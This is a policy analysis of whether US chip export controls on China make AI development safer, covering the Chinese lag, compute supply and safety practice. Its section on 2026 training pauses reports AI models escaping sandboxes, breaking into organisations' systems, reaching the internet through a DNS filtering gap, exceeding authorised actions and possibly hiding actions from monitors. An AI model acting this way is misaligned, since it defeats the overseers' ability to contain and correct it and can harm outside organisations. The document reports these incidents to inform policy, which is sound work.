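*GPS-Bench* (2026), a simulation rather than a mathematical model, includes the American chip rules of 2022. Language models played 13 governments, companies and other groups, with instructions based on each one's public record. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. One bloc planned a factory in Arizona that would not serve China, while the other planned Chinese chip funds and shared open models. The simulated Chinese government preferred to keep the controls because it could use them to justify self-reliance.

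This resembles what has happened since 2022, but the language models may have reproduced those events from their training data instead of predicting them. The models were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, and their training data probably included news about the real controls and China's response.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris called Intelligence Rising, in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out similar decisions. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That increase was a judgement by the people running the exercise, so it is evidence of their beliefs about chip bans rather than of a ban's actual effects.

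### Assumptions that decide the result

The models' predictions differ mostly because their assumptions about the laggard differ. If the laggard cannot win once the leader responds, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, a wider lead always makes the race safer unless enmity rises with it. If the laggard has some chance of winning with worse technology, a wider lead can make it reckless. Real developers are closer to the second case, since nobody knows exactly how much capability superintelligence requires or which method will achieve it first.

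Most of the models also end when one developer wins, and in several of them only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a developer that comes second can keep working and lose control of its own system a year later. Jensen and colleagues allow for this in the version of their model where every developer can cause a disaster. A restriction that keeps China in second place only delays that danger.

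Treating a country as one player is especially misleading for the United States. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians and other groups within a country compete with each other, and that an approaching election can matter more to a government than the national interest. No single actor controls a country's lead and can decide to use it up.

A developer without rivals might still not slow down, although in most of these models developers cut precautions only to beat someone else. Jensen and colleagues note that their result about large subsidies no longer strictly holds if developers value better AI for its own sake, as companies do when they can sell it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* identifies three sources of the incentive to race: competition with rivals, impatience for the benefits, and bearing only part of the harm from a disaster. Holding a rival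 back affects the competition but doesn't make a developer more patient or more concerned about harm to others.

The prize may also be smaller than the models assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country gains a decisive advantage only if somebody there stays in control of its AI, which becomes less likely if AI systems rapidly build better ones. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed this, they would have less reason to race. But governments act on their own estimates of the prize and the danger, and most of these models assume both sides make the same estimates.

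For export controls, the most serious limitation is that hostility stays fixed when the lead changes. None of the mathematical models here derives how much more hostile a player becomes when another restricts its compute. In the example at the beginning of this section, the formula gives a break-even enmity of 0.75, but whether a chip ban would push enmity above or below that level depends on how Chinese leaders would react, which the formula doesn't include.

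## How far the restrictions have slowed Chinese developers

Restrictions can make the AI race safer by widening the American lead only if they slow Chinese developers. Nobody can measure this effect directly, because we can't observe how Chinese developers would have progressed if they had kept buying American chips freely after 2022. If the best Chinese models are seven months behind today, they might have been two months behind without the controls, or they might still have been seven.

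Chinese developers have other handicaps that could explain part of the lag. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation, points out that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies pay researchers roughly an eighth of what American companies do. Qian thinks Chinese companies struggle to recruit from the United States partly because researchers there have more compute to try out ideas, so by limiting the supply of chips, the controls may also be causing some of the staff shortage.

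"Gap" can also refer to differences in what the best models can do, how much compute a country has, or how many users its companies can serve, and these can change independently. A developer can train a model that nearly matches American ones on tests and still lack the chips to run it for its customers. For loss of control, what the models can do probably matters most. Compute also matters because it limits how many copies of a capable system a developer can run at once, including copies that do AI research.

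### The distance between the best models

The most detailed estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated until then, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from educational testing, where a statistician can work out from many students' answers both how able each student is and how hard each question is. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

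1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. The closest American match for DeepSeek V4 was OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, in August 2025. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

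DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. This differs from CAISI's estimate because of the choice of tests. On one set of mathematics contest problems, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent, so the problems were too easy to tell them apart. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek 44 per cent. Unpublished tests are probably the better guide, since no developer can train on them, and CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but its estimate is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found.

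Two months later the lag looked shorter. Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it to an American model from the previous December or, on hacking skills alone, to one from February. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, ran 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, and Clark (2026) quotes the results in *Import AI 465*. UK AISI was comparing open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but both of the open-weight models it names are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a later comparison by Epoch AI.

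| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, hacking only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, quoted by Clark, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
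| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Any estimate of the Chinese lag depends heavily on its date. The lag is shortest when a strong Chinese model comes out, and it grows by a month every month until the next one. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on one index soon after its release in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The index had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the change in the ranking exaggerates how far they fell behind.

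Gaps expressed as percentages are even less informative. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had shrunk to a record low of about 3 per cent. Two models can be 3 per cent apart because they are nearly equal in ability, or because the test is so easy that both get almost everything right.

If the controls work by limiting compute, and American developers keep adding compute faster than Chinese ones, the lag should grow. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) suggested that this might happen within a year or two. In the first of those years it apparently did not, at least in hacking, where UK AISI found that the lag fell from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The autumn figures could be the start of a widening or the usual wait for the next Chinese release. The difference in ability can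 also grow while the lag in months stays the same, because if American models improve twice as fast, a seven-month lag is twice as large a difference in ability.

Chinese models that trail the best American ones can still have dangerous capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, but in one of its ten attempts it completed the whole attack. The simulated network had no defenders, but some real networks are weakly defended, and an escaped AI system would need to be able to break into one. The controls may have delayed this ability in Chinese models but have not prevented it.

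### Chipmaking tools

The clearest effect of the restrictions is on China's ability to make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories use to print the finest circuit patterns. American officials began pressing the Dutch government to block their sale to China in 2018. According to AI Frontiers, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would otherwise have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more, and it might by now have been second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips.

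Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Chinese buyers had legally imported about a million of Nvidia's weaker chips in 2024. Huawei had also obtained more than 2 million chips illegally from TSMC, through a shell company, until 2024. That is more than ten times the annual output Lutnick expected, so Huawei's sales in this period are a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make. McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce at most 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests that it still has not caught up.

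Huawei's individual chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. Nvidia's new Rubin chip can perform up to 25 times as many operations a second as the 950DT does at its fastest setting, and it moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck, because the Chinese company that would make it cannot buy EUV machines either, and in 2025 Huawei was still buying or smuggling most of what it needed from abroad.

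China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to run large numbers of inefficient chips. Qian doubts that this helps much while China lacks the chips and memory to use the power.

The claim about SMIC is still a guess about what would have happened without the restrictions. It assumes that the Chinese government would have invested heavily in SMIC once the company had the machines, which seems likely given how much the government already spends on chipmaking. But the EUV ban came three years before the rules of October 2022, so those rules account for only part of the effect. Weak domestic chipmaking also holds back Chinese AI developers only if they cannot get chips elsewhere.

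### Chips from abroad

AI Frontiers concluded in mid-2025 that controls on AI chips had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". This may be because compute matters less than people thought, or because Chinese developers were still getting it through smuggling, rented data centres and the weaker chips that Nvidia could legally sell them. The evidence fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, so the record up to 2025 is better evidence of the effects of leaky controls than of what tight ones would do.

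Smuggled chips are the hardest of these supplies to count. Most of the schemes journalists have uncovered involved fairly small numbers of chips, but there have been so many that the total is probably large, though smuggling millions of chips every year would be difficult. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, made on X in November 2026. He wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. Even if this is true, the companies could have rented the chips in Malaysia instead of using smuggled ones.

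Chinese developers now rent a large part of their computing capacity. Singh also reports a projection by the Institute for Progress that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The rule of November 2026 is intended to keep it from reaching a third.

Losing all of this rented compute would set China back by about six weeks if it makes up a quarter of the country's compute, and by about two months if it makes up a third. This assumes that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months of progress, as the institute's figures for the American lead imply. Either delay is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants for safety work.

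For frontier models the true figure is probably higher. Chinese developers rent mainly to get the best Nvidia chips, and a large training run needs thousands of good chips working together, which older chips scattered around China cannot easily replace. The loss would also be uneven. Paul Triolo told Voice of America (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers, many of which train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) repeats a report in The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The rule could therefore badly delay Moonshot while hardly affecting a competitor with enough chips at home. China's overall lag would then depend on how good that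 competitor's model was.

### Running models at home and abroad

Developers need chips to run models as well as to train them. After releasing R1 in early 2025, DeepSeek had to limit access to its service, presumably because it could not meet demand. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, said that year that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by making it scarcer or more expensive to run.

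Despite the shortage, up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle, according to press reports. AI Frontiers attributes this to state-owned companies, especially telecoms operators, that bought chips and managed their data centres badly. The controls may have encouraged these purchases by signalling to Beijing that computing capacity was valuable, which gave state companies a political reason to buy chips they had little use for, though the article acknowledges that the evidence for this is weak. If much of the capacity was idle, a count of the chips in China overstates what its best developers could use, and some of the shortage came from bad management rather than the controls.

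The controls have had a clearer effect on what China can build in other countries. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its home market, so it has almost none to sell abroad. By mid-2025 the only known deal was for 3,000 Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government withdrew the announcement. Almost every AI data centre outside China therefore runs on Western chips. This is also why American rules can apply to a Chinese company renting computing power in Johor.

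The restrictions have not kept Chinese models out of other countries. Many small and medium-sized American businesses run Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap. This seriously limits how much the restrictions reduce loss-of-control risk. A chip shortage may prevent Z.ai from serving a million foreign customers, but those customers could still run GLM-5.2 themselves.

### Whether scarcity has made developers more efficient

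Some people think the controls have backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient, and there is evidence that their models are efficient. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size, and Moonshot credits the improvement in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's architecture.

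This evidence doesn't show that scarcity caused the efficiency. Every developer wants to cut costs, and CAISI worked from the prices developers charge, which depend on profit margins as well as engineering. Some of the apparent efficiency may also come from distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In a Reuters investigation carried by HeadTopics as *Chinese entities use US AI model outputs for distillation*, a former Alibaba engineer explains that distillation appeals to companies short of compute because an American model answers a hard question once and the Chinese team can reuse the answer. The saving in China therefore depends on compute that an American company has already used.

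A shortage of chips could also make efficient methods harder to find, even though it gives companies a stronger reason to look for them. Researchers discover these methods by running experiments, most of which fail, and Qian says that compute shortages leave Chinese researchers less free to test new ideas.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has repeatedly called chip bans the company's real problem. He might be exaggerating in the hope of getting help from his own government. But DeepSeek is the company that people most often cite as proof that scarcity helps, and it would be odd for him to keep asking for more chips if they would make the company worse. Most likely, scarcity did push Chinese developers towards methods that need less computing power, and they would have built better models with more chips.

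The efficiency argument matters for loss of control even if the export controls have slowed China overall. Small groups that could not otherwise afford a capable model can use the methods DeepSeek publishes. To the extent that the controls led to such methods, they have helped lower the compute needed to build dangerous systems.

### The delays of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, that American measures were slowing Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power.

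A Hindustan Times opinion column said that chip and distillation controls were "palpably slowing Chinese progress" in a matter of weeks. Reuters reported more cautiously that one source blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. It mentioned the chip rule only as a risk that could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

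The chip rule is very unlikely to have caused the delay so far, because it had been in force for only seven days and existing suppliers had until February to get a licence. A model of GLM-5.5's planned size, 3 trillion parameters, takes months to prepare and train, and such projects run late for many reasons. Z.ai is also listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so people close to it have a motive to blame Washington for a missed date. Moonshot's figure is a forecast of what would happen if it lost access completely, which it had not. It released Kimi K3 in July, so on its usual schedule its next major model was not due until January 2027, and it was too early to tell whether that model would be late.

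The supply of rented chips was also changing quickly in November. Asian data centres had begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen by 7 per cent since the end of October. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the combined short-term effect of the chip and distillation measures as a "total lockdown". An education technology entrepreneur quoted in the same article had noticed almost no effect, because companies that build applications seldom train their own models. These reports cover only access to chips and the mood in the industry, and evidence about the models themselves will take longer to appear.

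Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that safeguards against distillation can delay minor releases soon, because they affect post-training. He expects the loss of foreign compute to take longer to have an effect, because it affects the initial training runs behind flagship models. However, the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Qian cites, projects that post-training will take up 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. If Chinese developers are moving the same way, a shortage of chips will slow post-training as well as initial training.

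How much the rule ultimately slows China will depend largely on whether its developers can train on Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, and Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because nobody yet knows whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through a long training run at the level of the leading Western developers. If they can't, the American lead should grow well beyond the seven months or so of recent years. But if Huawei's systems prove reliable, the rule will have pushed the best Chinese customers for foreign computing power towards domestic chipmakers, as the Hindustan Times column warns. Chan thinks the gap may widen in the near term and the Chinese industry may later become harder to cut off.

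## Safety work at the leading and the restricted companies

Chinese developers are about seven months behind, so American developers could in principle spend up to seven months on safety before a Chinese model caught up. Supporters of restrictions expect American developers to use at least part of that time for safety. Many supporters also assume that Chinese developers neglect safety, and a critic could add that a shortage of chips makes them neglect it more. In 2026 two American companies stopped some of their training for safety reasons, so what leading developers do can now be compared with what supporters expect.

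### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the early versions, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise, which had applied whatever its competitors did, with a conditional one.

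Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

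The new policy contains three promises that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
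| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's working test for "highly capable" is demanding. A model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

The first promise closely resembles the argument that a leader who is far enough ahead can slow down, but it applies only if Anthropic has such a lead over every competitor, including American ones. If China were five years behind and OpenAI only two months behind, the promise would not require Anthropic to delay, so chip controls alone could never trigger it.

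In its explanation, Anthropic also refers to other developers in general and names no country. The change is therefore evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, but it provides little evidence about the effect of competition with China in particular. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

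Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it aims to have independent experts review these reports. It also publishes safety goals, though it calls them "not hard commitments". In July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI announced its first training pause of the year on 18 August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where a developer trains and tests a system. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company responded to the escape by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) also attributes the pause to security concerns. The pause lasted two weeks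 and applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, for models OpenAI was preparing for release. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills. A month earlier, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

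OpenAI paused training again in September. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a model in training was trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog on 20 September. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS requests, the lookups that turn web addresses into network addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different set of incidents and notes that it was the company's second in three months.

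The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

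The table compares these steps with a Chinese lag of seven months, or about 213 days.

| Step | What prompted it | Length | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training for release, August | A model escaped its sandbox | 2 weeks | 7% |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | It followed break-ins by Anthropic's models | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | 5% |
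| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | 18 to 48 days by 18 November | 8 to 23% |
| Amodei asks for a general slowdown, September | AI systems were speeding up AI research, and the summer's incidents | 1 to 2 years | 170 to 340% |

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, or about an eighth of the lead over Chinese developers. They are weak evidence for export controls, because the company could have paused for that long even with a lead of only two months.

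The pauses may not have reduced the American lead at all. Researchers measure the lead from the best American model, whoever makes it, and a pause at OpenAI does not stop Anthropic or Google. Estimates of China's lag from July and November are almost the same. They are too rough to rule out a small change, but they don't suggest that the pauses helped China catch up.

OpenAI paused even though the competitors most likely to benefit were American. This counts against the idea that companies in a close race can never stop. It does not show that a company will use its lead for safety, since OpenAI acted only after its systems had got out. By then it had other reasons to stop, such as the risk of more break-ins at other organisations and the legal and political trouble that would follow.

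OpenAI gave only security reasons for its September pause in training and for the restart, and did not mention China among them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei did discuss China, but as a limit on how long a slowdown could last.

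### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI used the September pause mainly to build stronger barriers around its models, which now train on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then had its strongest models try to break out. The Tribune reports that these agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It considers the new protections sufficient for now but admits, according to Exame, that future models may find other ways out.

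This work is useful, and 11 days may be enough for much of it, but it is different from the alignment and interpretability research that Amodei wants to use a slowdown for. OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxes during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Better sandboxes make an untrustworthy model less likely to escape, but they do not make it trustworthy, and each more capable model will test them again.

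METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches.

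In November OpenAI wrote that it now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. If they remain in place, they could eventually shorten the lead more than its few weeks of paused training. But a company can relax its own rules when a competitor gets ahead, as Anthropic's change in February showed.

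### The lead as a reason against safety rules

The White House provided the clearest case of China being the stated reason for avoiding a safety measure. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but postponed it. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) says the order was expected to set up a voluntary framework for the government to look at AI models before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) says the plan arose from fears that very capable systems, such as Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos, could threaten national security and the economy through cyberattacks.

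Trump called off the signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to begin. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him calling the lead "very substantial" and saying that the order "could have been a blocker". He also mentioned jobs and said he disliked certain aspects of the text.

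This order would have been an easy first step for a government willing to use its lead for safety. The framework was voluntary, so companies in a hurry could have declined. Trump believed the lead was large but would not risk even a little of it. This supports the worry that people who value a lead for military or economic reasons will be reluctant to spend it on safety.

The postponement is less useful as evidence against export controls. Trump's Commerce Department had recently approved large chip sales to Chinese buyers, so the administration was willing to risk part of the lead for exports, though not for safety checks. Politicians can cite the lead over China against safety rules whether chip controls are strict or loose, and the controls did not directly cause the postponement.

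### Safety practice at Chinese companies

Chinese developers publish very little about the safety of individual models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives its results:

| | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
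| A published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 95% |

The companies include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Some may have tested their models privately. The average is about 95 releases per company, so many of the 857 must be small variants of other models, for which a developer might see no need to publish a separate test. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it doesn't measure how much worse they are than American ones. Still, nine results at or before launch is very few for an industry that releases so many open-weight models.

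Chinese regulators require security assessments for generative AI services. By June 2026, companies had completed the official filing for 924 services and registered another 573 applications or functions, according to *烏鎮峰會發布網路發展藍皮書 陸日均Token調用量2年增逾千倍* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. American developers face no equivalent federal requirement, since even the order that Trump postponed would have been voluntary. However, the Chinese rules place great weight on what a service tells the public, and a model that gives acceptable answers about politics can still be able to break out of a sandbox.

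Some official Chinese bodies have begun to pay attention to more extreme risks. In January 2026 CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a framework for safety practice in companies. It acknowledges that defences are still at an exploratory stage and that testing is getting harder. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. This criticism is harder to dismiss as American propaganda because it comes from a Chinese institution.

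Independent monitoring in China is also growing. On 19 July 2026, the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI launched the second version of its platform for monitoring frontier AI risks, as multiple models crossed what the consultancy's *AI Safety in China* calls a "key threshold". The think tank's low ranking of loss of control may therefore soon be out of date.

In March, the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, announced annual reports that would track advances in AI, assess the most serious risks and encourage better governance (World Internet Conference, 2026). It released the first at the summit in early November, under a title that translates as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026: Risk Perception and Collaborative Governance*. *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会成果丰硕*, an article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, lists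 the report among the summit's results (夏, 2026). The summit's main theme was open-source AI, and the organisers also issued an 18-point initiative on making AI more open, with safety as one of its four areas.

Engineers from two companies discussed the conflict between openness and safety at the 2026 Wuzhen summit. 赵 (2026), in *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*, an article on the Guangming news site, quotes Gao Xi of DeepSeek as saying that closed models have safety problems too, and that malice can come from people or from AI. He accepted that open release could make the problems worse, and said his colleagues were dealing with this by analysing their models and limiting some abilities of the open versions. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said open models carry extra dangers because a developer cannot take them back or repair every copy, and outsiders can remove their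 safeguards.

These remarks show that people who build leading Chinese models understand the risk, and Gao's account suggests that DeepSeek does some safety work before release. But the remarks were made on stage and included no figures, so they don't show which abilities DeepSeek limits or how well those limits work.

Political support for AI safety in China is real but has other motives. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged in June 2025 that Beijing backed its AI safety institute mostly to take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was growth through innovation. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which DigiChina's *Forum* takes as a sign of how much attention the government now gives to AI. Neither the support for the institute nor the speech is much evidence of what happens inside Z.ai or Moonshot before they release a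 model.

Amodei may be right that Chinese developers take risks that American companies try to prevent. The companies' publications fit his claim but don't prove it. The serious escapes that the public knows about happened at American companies, but this doesn't show that Chinese developers are safer. OpenAI knows about its escapes because it monitored its agents and then searched its records, and it later informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. A developer that neither monitored its agents nor searched its records could have had similar incidents without noticing them. American models were also more capable, which made them better at escaping.

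### Whether a shortage of chips reduces safety work

No study appears to have measured whether losing access to chips makes a developer do less safety work. The closest evidence is *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which includes safety among the areas in which China is building around its compute constraints. This description of how the industry adapts would be consistent with either more or less safety work.

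The idea is plausible because some safety work needs a lot of compute. When OpenAI set teams of its best models to attack its sandboxes, it used chips that could have trained or run other models. A company with a sixteenth of the compute would give up a larger share of it by doing the same. If the company was already behind, it might also feel that it had no time for long tests.

But a shortage of chips can hardly explain why SemiAnalysis found no disclosure for 813 models. Publishing a test result takes almost no computing power, and many basic safety tests take little compared with training. Chinese companies also did not routinely publish such results before the controls began in October 2022, and few developers anywhere did then. Habit, the lack of any rule requiring publication, and commercial pressure are simpler explanations. A company that releases a new model every few weeks has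 little time to document each one.

Trailing the best American models might also make Chinese officials and developers more likely to think that dangerous systems are still far off, and so to put off preparing for them. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority did so because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. If export controls lengthen the lag, they could strengthen this belief, but they would also delay the arrival of a dangerous Chinese model. Which effect is larger would depend on how quickly Chinese developers could improve their safeguards once they came to see the danger as near.

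The controls may have more influence on how companies release their models. A company without enough chips to serve customers abroad can still win users by publishing its model and letting them run it on their own hardware. That would give restricted developers another reason to release models openly, which Liu considers the hardest form of release to correct. Joseph Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, gave a different reason for openness at the Wuzhen summit, saying that only open source could make AI widely available. Open models also attract outside developers and help a company compete with better-known American services, so they would probably be common in China even without a chip shortage.

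The November 2026 rule on remote access may allow a rough test of whether scarce compute reduces safety work. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on rented foreign chips. If their safety disclosures or testing fell behind those of less affected Chinese companies during 2027, this would be the first direct sign of such an effect. Researchers would need to record what each company does now, before the existing data centres reach their licensing deadline in February.

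## Restrictions on models, researchers and scientific exchange

A chip ban affects safety work indirectly, by limiting what a developer can train and test, while a restriction on a model or a research institute can stop the work directly. Outside evaluators need access to the models they test, security teams want to use models to find software flaws before attackers do, and safety researchers may want to share unpublished results with someone at a blacklisted laboratory.

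A chip ban takes a year or more to affect a rival's models, but a developer can cut off access to a model hosted on its servers within hours. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once they have been downloaded.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

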